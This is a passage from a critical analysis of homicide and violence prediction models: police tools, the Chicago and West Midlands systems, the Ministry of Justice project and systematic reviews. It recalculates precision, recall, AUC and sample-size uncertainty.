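The full Danger Assessment did not separate the women much better. Messing and colleagues sorted the 254 women into its four levels of danger. Of the 32 women at the lowest level, 2 later suffered near-fatal violence, compared with 5 of 53 at the second level, 5 of 58 at the third and 16 of 111 at the highest. Flagging the top two levels would have identified 21 of the 28 women who suffered such violence, a recall of 75 percent, with a precision of about 12 percent. A tool can perform much worse when researchers follow abused women over time, because women at the same starting point differ less from one another than murdered women do from living controls.

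A low-precision flag can still be worthwhile if the help that follows works. At follow-up, high-danger women who had spoken to a counsellor reported less frequent and less severe violence than high-danger women whom police had referred before the programme began. They were also more likely to have applied for a protection order (an estimated 41 percent against 30 percent). But only 62 percent of the high-danger women spoke to a counsellor, and those who agreed to the call may already have been more willing to take protective steps. Messing and colleagues adjusted for some differences, such as earlier protective actions, but they could not randomise.

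### A comparison across different samples

Verrey and colleagues put these results in the same table as their own and concluded that their model outperformed every tool that could be used with police data. They gave the Lethality Screen an AUC of 0.37, but the method they used for their own models gives 0.57. An AUC below 0.5 would mean that the women the screen flagged were less likely to suffer near-fatal violence than the others, but 13 percent of the flagged women suffered it, compared with 4 percent of the rest.

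The reported value, 0.3747, probably comes from a mistake in geometry. It is half the product of the screen's recall (0.9286) and the share of women it flagged (205/254), which gives the area of the triangle under the line from the bottom left corner of the plot to the screen's point. Such a calculation leaves out the area to the right of the point and uses the share of all women flagged instead of the false positive rate.

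The other AUCs in the table do not measure the same thing either. The next table gives each tool's recalculated balanced accuracy and the precision it would have if 10 percent of its sample had the outcome and its recall and specificity stayed the same.

| Tool | Base rate in its sample | Reported precision | AUC given by Verrey and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | Precision at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
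| London model | 9.5% | 19% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 20% |
| Metropolitan Police's existing risk rating | 9.5% | 19% | 0.54 | 0.62 | 20% |
| Danger Assessment (short version) | about 15% | 25% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 17% |
| Lethality Screen | 11.5% | 13% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 12% |
| H-Scale | 10.1% | 19% | – | 0.72 | 19% |

The Danger Assessment's higher precision, which Verrey and colleagues took as a sign of fewer false positives, came from the higher base rate in its sample. At a common base rate, its precision is lower than the London model's. Its advantage in AUC also disappears, because 0.79 cannot be the average of its recall and specificity and probably comes from a full curve. The comparison is still not fair after recalculation, because the studies differed in their people and outcomes. One study used homicides that had already happened, and another used near-fatal violence over seven months.

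Only the comparison with the police's existing risk rating used the same cases. The London model's recall was 78 percent and the rating's was 44 percent, but the model also flagged 40 percent of the cases and the rating about 22 percent. A flag from either multiplies the odds of a homicide by about 2.2. Flagging more cases does not fully explain the model's higher recall. To match it by flagging extra cases at random, the police rating would have had to flag about 68 percent of the non-homicides, compared with the model's 36 percent. Verrey and colleagues report a difference in AUC of 0.17, but the difference in balanced accuracy is about 0.09.

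### Homicides by neighbourhood and month

A sample can have about as many positives as negatives without being enriched. In *Prediction of Homicides in Urban Centers*, Ribeiro, Meneses and colleagues (2020) forecast whether each neighbourhood of Belém, a city of about 1.4 million people in northern Brazil, would have at least one homicide in the following month. They used the month of the year and police counts of 34 types of incident in the neighbourhood, from theft to noise. Of the 2,004 neighbourhood-months in the data, 1,034 (52 percent) were followed by a month with a homicide.

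The data were balanced because each unit covered a whole neighbourhood for a month and the homicide rate was high. Belém had 74.3 homicides per 100,000 people in 2017, or a little over 1,000 a year. The 2,004 neighbourhood-months equal about 56 neighbourhoods over three years, with up to 25,000 people in each. By contrast, at most about 5 percent of neighbourhood-days would have had a homicide. Ribeiro and colleagues also tried forecasting by day and by week, but found no strong relationship between their inputs and the outcome.

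They randomly split the data into 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing, with the same proportion of positives in each, and mention no resampling. The 602 test cases therefore kept the natural rate for the neighbourhoods in the study, with 311 positives and 291 negatives. They left out islands and rural areas because of inconsistent records. They also left out any neighbourhood that had a month without recorded crime, which probably removed some of the quietest places.

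The best model, a random forest, correctly classified 76 percent of the positives and 76 percent of the negatives, so its accuracy was also 76 percent, compared with 52 percent for predicting a homicide every time. Its precision was about 77 percent. Accuracy is a reasonable measure here because the classes are nearly equal in size and Ribeiro and colleagues consider predicting a month without a homicide as important as predicting one with a homicide. The random forest did not perform statistically significantly better than nine of the ten other algorithms.

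It is less clear that the model adds much to what local police already know. Ribeiro and colleagues removed the neighbourhood's identity from the inputs because, for some neighbourhoods, it predicted the outcome with almost 80 percent accuracy by itself. A forecast that repeated each neighbourhood's usual result might therefore do almost as well as the model, but they do not report one. The random split also put months from every year in both the training and test data, so unlike the Chicago test, this test does not show how well the model would forecast a later year.

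Ribeiro and colleagues chose inputs that are not specific to Belém so that other cities could copy the method, but the base rate would differ in those cities. In a neighbourhood of 25,000 people with the average homicide rate of England and Wales, about 1.7 percent of months would have a homicide. A model with the same recall and specificity as the one in Belém would have a precision of about 5 percent there. Its accuracy would be 76 percent, far below the 98 percent from always predicting no homicide.

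## Prediction systems built by or for the police

Police forces and ministries also build forecasting models for their own use. They seldom describe these models in journals, so outsiders learn about them from committee papers, audits and freedom of information requests. The best-documented example in England is the Most Serious Violence model, whose developers had to submit papers to an independent ethics committee.

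### The Most Serious Violence model

The National Data Analytics Solution, a project funded by the Home Office and led by West Midlands Police, builds analytical tools for several forces. Its *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) describes a model meant to forecast which people already known to the police would commit a first offence of serious violence with a gun or knife in the next 24 months. A person counted as a positive only if police charged them with such an offence and they had no earlier offence of most serious violence.

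The team used four police forces' records of crimes, intelligence, custody and organised crime groups. For each person, it calculated measures such as the number of past offences, how closely the text of police reports matched reports about guns and knives, and how close the person's contacts were to people charged with serious violence. It left out ethnicity, gender and location. It trained three kinds of model on data from before 2014 and tested them on data from 2015 and 2016. Precision was the team's main measure, and a random forest scored highest, with 54 percent for the West Midlands and 74 percent for West Yorkshire.

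The team also required a precision of at least 50 percent, to limit the number of people the police would have to deal with. A list that meets this condition can still miss nearly everyone who goes on to stab or shoot someone.

An internal reviewer suggested training the model on equal numbers of positives and negatives instead of one positive for every nine negatives. The team tried it and precision "dropped significantly", which they attributed to the data lost through undersampling. Balancing also inflates scores, so precision may instead have fallen because the model flagged more people at the same threshold. The drop in precision alone is not enough to tell which happened.

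In March 2020 the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) reported a coding error in how the training data were defined. The team had concluded that the available data could not be used to identify people before their first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision". In a paper for the committee's July meeting, the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) withdrew the claim that 54 or 74 of every 100 people flagged would commit such an offence, and said the real precision was "significantly lower".

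Testing on later years had not exposed the mistake, because such a test shows whether past patterns still hold but cannot correct an error in the code that defines the cases. A comparison with the base rate might have raised doubts sooner. The July paper gives a 1.9 percent chance of picking a serious violent offender at random from about 400,000 people, and first offences with a gun or knife must be rarer. If the rate was similar in both forces, the original figures meant that the model's list contained at least 28 times as many offenders as a random list in the West Midlands, and at least 39 times as many in West Yorkshire. The 500 people at the top of Heller and colleagues' Chicago ranking had 19 times the average risk. A list of 100 people can have a higher ratio than a list of 500, but the gap was wide enough to justify checking the code.

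### Easier outcomes and higher precision

After correcting the code, the team compared five versions of the outcome, which varied in whether the offence had to be the person's first, whether it had to involve a weapon, and whether the weapon had to be a gun or knife. Precision rose sharply when the team removed all these conditions, and they chose that version, which counts any offence of most serious violence by anyone known to the police. Its precision was still lower than the figures they had withdrawn.

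Much of such a rise would come from the higher base rate. If a flag multiplies the odds of offending by 25, precision is 11 percent at a base rate of 0.5 percent and 33 percent at 1.9 percent. People who have already committed serious violence are also easier to identify than people who have not.

However, the broader outcome made the list less useful for its original purpose, which was to reach people before their first serious offence. The team acknowledged that many people now at the top of the ranking had already had a lot of contact with the police, who had often tried to prevent them from being violent. The model had become more precise partly because it was identifying people the police already knew to be dangerous.

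A base rate of 1.9 percent among 400,000 people means about 7,600 offenders, so a list of 100 people could include at most 1.3 percent of them. The team also proposed a larger "elevated risk" group, for example 2,000 people of whom at least 600 would commit serious violence within two years. Such a group would have about 16 times the average risk and include about 8 percent of future offenders.

### The force's own list

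West Midlands Police already selected people for intervention through Project Guardian, its programme against knife crime and youth violence. The team reconstructed one month's list of 65 people from historical data and checked which of them the model rated as elevated risk. The last row of the table is the first row minus the second.

| | People | Serious violence within two years | Serious violence with a knife |
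|---|---|---|---|
| The force's list | 65 | 24 (37%) | 8 (12%) |
| On the list and rated elevated risk | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
| On the list but not rated elevated risk | 36 | 11 (31%) | 2 (6%) |

The team saw this as a sign that the model could improve the force's decisions. But picking 29 names from the list at random would have found at least 13 of the 24 violent offenders about 18 percent of the time. The result for knives is stronger, since a random choice would do as well only about 7 percent of the time, but it is based on only eight offenders. The team called the results preliminary and said they would have to repeat the comparison several more times.

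If the force had worked only with the 29 people in the overlap, it would have dropped 11 of the 24 people who went on to commit serious violence, a loss that the two precision figures do not measure. That might be sensible if officers could work with only 29 people, but if they had time for all 65, it would leave nearly half the future offenders without help.

Only three of the model's 100 highest-risk people were on the force's list, which also suggests that the model and the list were aimed at different people. Guardian concentrated on under-25s, while the model covered everyone known to the police.

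### The ethics committee's decision

On 1 July 2020, the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2020) voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. According to the minutes, it did so partly because it did not know how the model would improve on current decisions about preventing youth violence, or why the team considered the model's precision sufficient. It also wanted detailed safeguards against disproportionate use and against coercive interventions that could harm young people. The committee had raised these concerns more than once without getting a clear answer.

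At the meeting, the project's representative defended the model's precision by comparing it with that of the force's own decisions. That is the right comparison for judging whether the model improves on those decisions, but it does not show whether either list is good enough to act on. A precision of 45 percent means 16 false alarms for 13 hits, and the committee could not weigh those errors without knowing whether the 16 people would be offered mentoring or repeatedly stopped and searched.

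The West Midlands Police Ethics Committee had asked the team a similar question in March, about whether police data lacked information that any forecast of violence would need. In December 2020, the force's analysts presented a model that predicted violent crime by square kilometre. The committee thought the plot of predicted against observed crime was not very compelling. An analyst replied that the model was probably doing better than a map of existing hotspots.

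The project later paused the Most Serious Violence model because it included predictive analytics. In its place, the National Data Analytics Solution's *Violent Crime* paper proposes a tool that describes current information and makes no forecasts. The tool still sorts people into categories. One covers people who have never been suspects in a violent crime but have committed or been suspected of another offence and have a direct link to someone recently involved in violence. Another covers the top 10 percent of violent offenders and suspects by the seriousness and recency of their offences. These categories can influence whom the police pay attention to, but because the tool makes no forecast, it has no precision or recall to report.

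### Reporting errors as counts of people

Another of the project's models searches police reports for signs of modern slavery. According to the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *WMP & Home Office Responses May 2020* (2020), one member misread a figure of about 60 percent as meaning that the model would correctly identify 60 of every 100 cases reviewed. The team replied that the figure was recall, 60.6 percent, and that 17.02 percent was the number of modern slavery cases the model failed to identify. But a model with a recall of 60.6 percent misses 39.4 percent of the cases, so the 17.02 percent must be a share of something else, perhaps of all the records in the test.

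A member also recommended the statistician David Spiegelhalter's advice to avoid terms such as "accuracy" and "false positive" and to describe what one would expect in a group of a stated size. The team suggested a format, and the committee adopted it:

- Out of a population of N people, we would expect to identify X as involved.
- Of those X people, we will have identified Y falsely.
- The model will fail to identify Z people in the population who are involved.

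The format lets readers quickly compare quite different forecasting models. The table uses the Philadelphia and Chicago test results and the team's example of an elevated-risk group.

| Forecast | N (people) | X (flagged) | Y (flagged falsely) | Z (missed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, charge of homicide or attempted homicide | 33,190 | 2,340 | 2,193 | 198 |
| Chicago, gunshot wound, top 500 | 327,181 | 500 | 417 | 2,744 |
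| Most Serious Violence, elevated-risk example | 400,000 | 2,000 | up to 1,400 | about 7,000 |

A reader can calculate precision, recall, the false positive rate and the base rate from these four numbers. Reporting all four makes it harder to confuse precision with recall, and prevents a developer from advertising a short, precise list without also stating how many people it missed. The format leaves out the length of the follow-up and what happens to the people flagged, so these need to be reported as well.

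The word "falsely" fits modern slavery reports better than forecasts. A report either concerns slavery or does not, but a person given a 30 percent risk who never offends may have had exactly that risk. For forecasts, "X people flagged, of whom Y did not go on to offend" would be clearer and would describe the model's results more fairly.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago police began using a forecast, the Strategic Subject List, several years before Heller and colleagues published theirs. It was meant to identify the people most likely to be involved in gun violence so that officers could intervene. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, evaluated the 2013 pilot in a 2016 study. The list had 426 names, and three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the year from March 2013 were on it.

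Those three deaths can be used to argue for or against the list. The people on it were killed at a rate of 0.7 percent in a year, about 47 times the rate for the city's 2.7 million residents, so the list did identify people in unusual danger. But its recall was 0.7 percent. In the committee's format, the police flagged 426 of 2.7 million people, 423 of whom were not killed, and missed 402 of the 405 people who were killed. Three deaths are also too few to estimate the risk precisely, and the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.15 to 2 percent.

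Saunders and colleagues then compared people on the list with similar people who were not, to see whether being listed had protected anyone. Those on the list were no less likely to be killed or shot, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers may have used the list to look for suspects after a shooting instead of to prevent one. The study found no evidence that the pilot saved lives, though so few people on the list died that it could not have detected a moderate effect on killings alone. Because it was not a randomised trial, some unmeasured difference between the groups could also have hidden a benefit.

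The department then developed further versions. Filter's highly critical *The Lessons of Chicago's Disastrous "Crime Prediction" Experiment* describes a system that was built on data about everyone arrested in the previous four years and that the police used for aggressive enforcement and enhanced prosecution. The department later discontinued the programme, and the city's Inspector General published a review of the models. Filter concludes that the models failed to predict violent crime accurately. For the pilot, at least, it is more exact to say that the list identified people at high risk but missed almost all the victims and led to no measurable benefit for the people on it.

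### The Homicide Prediction Project

Britain's Ministry of Justice began work on homicide prediction after the prime minister asked in 2021 whether sharing police data would improve the Probation Service's risk assessments. The public learned of the project in April 2025, when the Guardian reported on documents that the civil liberties group Statewatch had obtained through freedom of information requests. By then the ministry had changed the project's name from the "homicide prediction project" to "sharing data to improve risk assessment", according to the article, which Statewatch's *Media coverage* (2025) reproduces.

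According to the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a reply to Statewatch, analysts aimed to look for characteristics that raise the risk of committing homicide, test newer methods against the ministry's existing logistic regression, and find out whether police data added anything. They would use records from probation, prisons, the Police National Computer and local police. The cohort was people with at least one conviction and a full risk assessment before 2015.

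Statewatch called the project "chilling and dystopian" and asked the ministry to stop it. Its researchers argued that police data would build existing discrimination into the forecasts, and that data on mental health, addiction and disability were too sensitive for this purpose. They also cited a 2015 government study which found that the ministry's existing predictors worked less well for Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity offenders than for white offenders. The ministry could test a new model directly for this difference in how well it ranks offenders, but the objection to using health data would apply however well the model performed.

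Statewatch and the ministry also gave different accounts of whose data the project used. Statewatch reported that Greater Manchester Police had agreed to share data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. The ministry replied that the analysts had acquired police data only for the defined cohort. Both accounts could be partly right, because someone with a conviction may also appear in police records as a victim or a missing person.

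The ministry's main defence was that the work was for research only and would not affect any individual or directly change operations. But Desmarais's *Can governments stop killings before they happen?*, written for Euronews, reported that the ministry had promised in its data protection assessment that the final report would include a reflection on future operational use. In October 2024 the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024) stated that there had been no internal review of the project.

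### What the ministry's report contains

*Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025), published on 16 December 2025, followed 274,811 people for nine years from January 2015. The dataset had more than 1,500 variables for each person, from six sources. About 11,500 people, or 4.2 percent of the cohort, were convicted of serious violence in that time.

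The report no longer uses the word "homicide" for this outcome. The Ministry of Justice's *Target variable definition*, written for the project under its earlier name, lists 58 offences that count as "homicide", including wounding, strangulation, arson that endangers life and possessing a firearm with intent to endanger life. Setchi and colleagues estimate that courts in England and Wales convict people of more than 4,600 homicides and "homicide-like" offences a year, while about 600 homicides occur. If the ratio is similar in the cohort, about one in eight of the people counted as positive cases killed someone. A list on which 20 percent went on to commit serious violence would then contain 2 or 3 percent who killed someone.

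Setchi and colleagues recommend explainable boosting machines, which combine many small trees but let a user see how much each variable adds to a person's score. They found that incidents in prison and new ways of summarising criminal history could improve the current forecasts. Police data did not significantly improve them, but the evidence for this is limited because the two forces' records covered only 8.4 percent of the cohort, perhaps 1,000 of whom were convicted of serious violence. Setchi and colleagues say they had too little police data to test many hypotheses.

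The report compares the area under the precision-recall curve with its chance level, separately for men and women. The chance level is the base rate, which is 4.5 percent for men and 1.9 percent for women. Setchi and colleagues chose this measure because the outcome is rare, a justification that McDermott and colleagues dispute. The measure also does not closely reflect the decisions that staff make, because they sort people into low, medium and high risk.

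Two design choices make the figures hard to apply in practice. The nine-year follow-up raised the base rate, as the researchers intended, but a probation officer needs a forecast for the coming months more than one for the next nine years. The researchers also excluded anyone who died or was deported before 2024, and anyone who spent at least 90 percent of the period in custody. Nobody can apply these exclusions when making a forecast, because they depend on what happens afterwards. Taken literally, the custody rule would also remove a person who killed someone in early 2015 and was still in prison in 2024, which is the kind of case that is most important for a homicide forecast to identify.

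An outsider could judge the model from these figures, calculated on the 15 percent of the cohort that the researchers set aside for testing:

- the numbers of people flagged, flagged wrongly and missed, at the threshold staff would use and for a much shorter list;
- the same numbers for the ministry's existing predictor on the same people;
- how many of those flagged and missed were convicted of murder or manslaughter;
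- predicted and observed rates of serious violence by sex and ethnic group;
- all of these after two years as well as after nine.

The test set should contain about 41,000 people, of whom about 1,700 were convicted of serious violence. That is enough for useful overall estimates, but only about 70 of those convicted would be women. If recall for women were 50 percent, its confidence interval would run from about 39 to 61 percent.

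### Similar tools in 2026

The prison and probation service (HMPPS) already uses a tool of the kind in dispute. Its Risk of Serious Recidivism score includes a logistic regression that estimates the risk of homicide, wounding and other serious non-sexual violence. Setchi and colleagues say that scores of this kind inform reports to courts before sentencing and decisions about rehabilitation, always alongside professional judgement. *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance v3.3*, which HMPPS issued in March 2026, emphasises that staff should use the ministry's statistical predictors. "Research only" is therefore a correct description of the new model, but the study's recommendations concern a system that already affects people, and one of them is to use the new methods in the next generation of predictors.

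Setchi and colleagues also encourage police forces to develop their own predictors, provided they use credible data and guard against bias. When the report came out, West Midlands Police was testing two, neither of which was in operational use. One scores the harm associated with a person's current offending, and the other forecasts whether someone will move from minor to more serious offences. The force's ethics panel, whose remit is similar to the earlier committee's, examined predictive tools during the year, according to its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*.

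Other forecasting tools are no longer used or have produced unreliable results. Durham Constabulary used a random forest called HART to predict serious reoffending from 2016 to 2021, and Philadelphia used its probation forecasts from 2009 to 2017. In Bristol, the city council and Avon and Somerset Police built a database with records on nearly half a million people. Wilding and Burgess investigated the force's predictive tools and found some of the results unreliable (*Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*).

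## What reviews of violence prediction models report

Few police or ministry models have published tests, so most of the evidence on forecasting violence comes from academic studies. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviews 38 of these studies, which describe 40 models. It appeared as a preprint in November 2025, and the *Journal of Criminal Justice* published a revised version in July 2026.

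The reviewers searched nine databases and Google Scholar for studies available by September 2025. They included only "black box" models, such as random forests and neural networks, whose workings are hard to follow. They excluded models that forecast victims and models that did not separate violence from other reoffending. When a study compared several models, they kept the best one, so their figures reflect each study's most favourable result.

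The reviewers judged the studies' methods with PROBAST, a checklist that covers the participants, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. In general, a study was at high risk of bias if it did badly in any of these areas and the researchers had not tested the model on outside data.

### What the studies measured

The studies reported ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people, for 29 of the 40 models (72 percent). They reported accuracy or F1 for most of the others. The review's abstract gives an AUC range of 0.50 to 0.98, but the values in its results table range from 0.63 to 0.99. Sixteen models had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.80, and five had AUCs above 0.90.

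Only eight of the 38 studies (21 percent) reported calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. That count includes one study that gave only a Brier score, which can look good even when calibration is poor. Readers cannot check the predicted probabilities in the other 30 studies.

Three studies (8 percent) tested their models on data from a later period or another place, which researchers call external validation. All four models in those studies ranked people less well on the new data.

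| Outcome | AUC, original data | AUC, new data | New data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime by US soldiers | 0.81 | 0.77 | a later period |
| Violent behaviour, predicted partly from text | 0.98 | 0.91 | another place |
| Violent reoffending within six months | 0.85 | 0.69 | another place |
| Violent reoffending within two years | 0.78 | 0.68 | another place |

When AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.69, the share of pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order rises from 15 to 31 percent. Both reoffending models came from the one study that, according to Kozhevnikova and colleagues, took every required step to reduce bias. Careful methods therefore did not guarantee that a model would work elsewhere, and it is unknown how much performance would fall for the models in the 35 studies without external validation.

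The reviewers rated 31 of the 38 studies (82 percent) at high risk of bias, mostly because of flaws in the analysis. In six studies, the definition of the outcome may have included the predictors. Another common fault was training a model on too few events (cases with the outcome) for its number of predictors. Under PROBAST, complex models need at least 20 events per predictor and regression models need at least 10. One model of violence in hospital had 26 events and 67 predictors, yet its reported AUC was 0.91.

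According to the review's text, half of the models had fewer than 10 events per predictor, but its table shows 14 such models and gives no ratio for another 14. Either way, few models met the standard, which is crude. At 20 victims per predictor, the Chicago model's 1,411 predictors would have required 28,220 shooting victims, about ten years' worth at the city's rate. The model's test on a later period is better evidence than this ratio that it had not merely memorised its training data.

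Kozhevnikova and colleagues advise against putting any of the 40 models into use. They also recommend simpler methods, such as logistic regression, for routine records with a moderate number of predictors, because complex models rarely do better on such data.

### What the review shows about homicide

The review covers hardly any research on homicide. It omits the Chicago forecast, which predicts victims, and the Spanish H-Scale, which adds up points. It also omits the Philadelphia forest, possibly because its search required "machine learning", "deep learning" or "AI", and the Philadelphia researchers called their method statistical learning.

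Three of the 38 studies, judging by their titles, forecast killings. One is the London study by Verrey and colleagues. Another used Spanish legal documents to predict killings of women by their partners, and the third tried to identify future mass shooters in the United States. None of the three reported calibration or external validation.

The Spanish study reported an F1 of 0.87, which requires a precision of at least 77 percent. If one case in 10,000 ended in a killing, a flag would have to multiply the odds of a killing by more than 30,000 to reach that precision, so the study almost certainly used a sample in which killings were overrepresented. The mass-shooting study reported an accuracy of 91 percent, far below the accuracy of a rule that flags nobody in any real population.

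The other studies mostly forecast outcomes that are much more common than homicide. For example, an earlier BMJ review of studies of risk assessment tools from 1995 to the start of 2011 combined 73 samples, in which 23.7 percent of people offended. The median precision for violent offending was 41 percent. If the base rate for violent offending was also about 24 percent, flagged people had a little over twice the average odds of violence. A tool that identified people with the same increase in their odds of committing homicide, at a base rate of 0.1 percent, would be right about once in 450 flags.

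The review is therefore good evidence that researchers often test violence prediction models badly, but it cannot show how well homicide can be predicted. Its warnings about small numbers of events apply even more strongly to homicide, which is rarer than the outcomes in most of its studies.

### Why few events make every measure uncertain

The Philadelphia test included 345 people with a charge, enough to place recall between about 37 and 48 percent. If a model flags 8 of 20 killers, its recall is 40 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 22 to 61 percent. The model could be missing almost four fifths of killers or finding most of them.

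Adding more people who do not kill does not narrow this interval. If the Philadelphia researchers had tested three million more people without a charge, recall would still have been 147 out of 345. The extra people would only have made the estimate of the false positive rate more precise, and the existing 32,845 had already placed it between 6.4 and 6.9 percent.

ROC AUC has the same limit, although it uses everyone in the data. When there are far more negatives than positives, a standard approximation for its uncertainty is

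standard error of AUC ≈ √[ (2A² / (1 + A) − A²) / number of events ]

where A is the AUC. The number of negatives has dropped out of the formula. The table shows the confidence intervals for a model with a recall of 40 percent and an AUC of 0.80.

| Events in the test | Interval for recall | Interval for AUC | People needed at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22–61% | 0.68–0.92 | 20,000 |
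| 100 | 31–50% | 0.75–0.85 | 100,000 |
| 200 | 33–47% | 0.76–0.84 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 37–43% | 0.78–0.82 | 1 million |

A study of 20,000 people sounds large, but with 20 killings it could not tell an AUC of 0.70 from one of 0.90.

### How many events a test needs

The rule of 10 or 20 events per predictor applies to building a model. For testing one, the third part of *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* replaces the older minimum of 100 to 200 events with a calculation. Researchers decide how precisely they want to estimate each performance measure, calculate the sample size each one requires, and use the largest.

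One measure of calibration is the ratio of observed to expected events. For a rare outcome, the standard error of its logarithm is about one divided by the square root of the number of events. If the true ratio is 1, a study needs about 116 events for a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.2, and about 423 for one of 0.91 to 1.1. With 20 events, the interval runs from 0.65 to 1.55, so a model that overstated the risk by half could pass as well calibrated.

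In Chicago, where the test group included 2,827 victims, the ratio of 1.06 has an interval from about 1.03 to 1.10, so the model probably did understate the risk slightly.

### The 35,000 patients

In the best-known calculation about homicide, Large and four colleagues estimated in 2011 that services would have to detain 35,000 people with schizophrenia for a year to prevent one killing of a stranger. *Probability and loss* (Large and Nielssen, 2011) repeats the figure in a wider argument against sorting psychiatric patients into high and low risk.

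*Homicide of Strangers by People with a Psychotic Illness* (Nielssen, Bourget and colleagues, 2009) pooled seven studies from Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom to estimate the base rate. It found that people with psychosis kill an estimated one stranger a year for every 14.3 million inhabitants. If 1 percent of the population has a schizophrenia-related psychosis, that is one such killing a year for about every 140,000 patients.

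Large and colleagues then considered a hypothetical tool with a recall and a specificity of 80 percent, better than published tools achieve for violence. A flag from this tool multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.20, or 4, so one in 35,000 flagged patients would kill a stranger within the year. According to a psychologist's blog post, *Detecting schizophrenia myths* (Thompson, 2016), Large and colleagues applied the same tool to other harms.

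| Harm within a year | Base rate | Patients flagged for each correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| Assault, treated patients | 1 in 10 | about 3 |
| Violent crime | about 1 in 100 | 26 |
| Homicide, untreated patients | 1 in 600 | 151 |
| Homicide, treated patients | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Homicide of a stranger | 1 in 140,000 | 35,000 |

The figure of 35,000 is sensitive to its assumptions. If 0.5 percent of the population has schizophrenia instead of 1 percent, the figure falls to about 17,500. The confidence interval for the homicide rate alone gives a range from about 29,000 to 47,000. A stricter threshold would also lower the figure. For example, a tool that flagged only 30 percent of the killers and 2 percent of the other patients would produce about 9,300 flags for each correct one.

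The figure is also too low because services can assess only the patients they know. Of the 42 people with psychosis who killed strangers in a separate part of the study by Nielssen and colleagues, 27 (64 percent) had never received antipsychotic medication. If the tool covered only people who had received treatment, its recall could not exceed 36 percent of all such killers. Even if it found 80 percent of the killers it assessed, it would find only about 29 percent of the total. The base rate among known patients would also be lower than 1 in 140,000.

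Ryan, Nielssen and colleagues (2010), in *Clinical decisions in psychiatry should not be based on risk assessment*, had made a similar calculation with a real tool. In a test on 157 psychiatric patients over 20 weeks, the tool flagged 19 of the 28 who were violent and 36 of the 129 who were not. Ryan and colleagues calculated that, at the homicide rate for treated patients, 4,117 flagged patients would include one future killer. But the recall is based on only 28 people, so its interval runs from 49 to 82 percent, which alone moves the result between about 3,400 and 5,700. They also assumed that a tool for violence of any kind would find killers equally well, which was not true of the Spanish police's formula for repeated violence.

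Thompson objects that the headline figure describes the rarest harm in the table. The same tool would flag only two or three patients for each assault it correctly forecast. Monitoring could mean following up missed appointments and checking that patients take their medication, without detaining them. Thompson also found the homicide rates hard to believe and asked readers to check them. On these figures, patients with schizophrenia are less likely to kill a stranger than the average American is, which seems implausible. This is probably because none of the seven pooled studies came from the United States, where killing is much more common.

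Thompson's objection is right about cheap forms of help, but it doesn't weaken the case against detention. Detaining 35,000 people for a year takes away 35,000 years of freedom, or about 440 lifetimes of 80 years, and it prevents one death only if detention always works. No plausible weighing of false alarms against misses would justify that.

Services may not need to predict violence to offer inexpensive help. *Explaining Rare Acts of Violence*, published in 2011 after a mass shooting in Tucson, Arizona, accepts that nobody can predict such killings but argues that better access to treatment would still prevent some violence. Large and Nielssen also want services to offer treatment according to need. They add that a tool for predicting one harm can mislead doctors about another, since depressed mood is linked to a higher risk of suicide and a lower risk of violence. Their position is strongest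 when services can treat everyone. When treatment places are short, someone still has to choose who gets them, even if nobody ranks the patients.

### What a study should report

Kozhevnikova and colleagues found that published models fall short of TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of 27 items that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024 for medical prediction models. It asks researchers to report, among other things:

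- the number of people and events in each analysis, and why the sample was large enough;
- how the test data differ from the training data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors;
- any method used to correct class imbalance, the reason for it, and any recalibration afterwards;
- how they chose the threshold, if the model sorts people into classes;
- performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups;
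- whether a protocol, the data and the code are available.

Several of the homicide studies would have been easier to judge if they had followed it. The Philadelphia comparison of regression with the random forest would have stated its threshold, and the London study would have explained how its sample differed from ordinary abuse reports.

The checklist improves just the reporting of a study, so researchers could complete every item and still have only 20 killings in their test data. It is written for healthcare and does not bind police forces or ministries.
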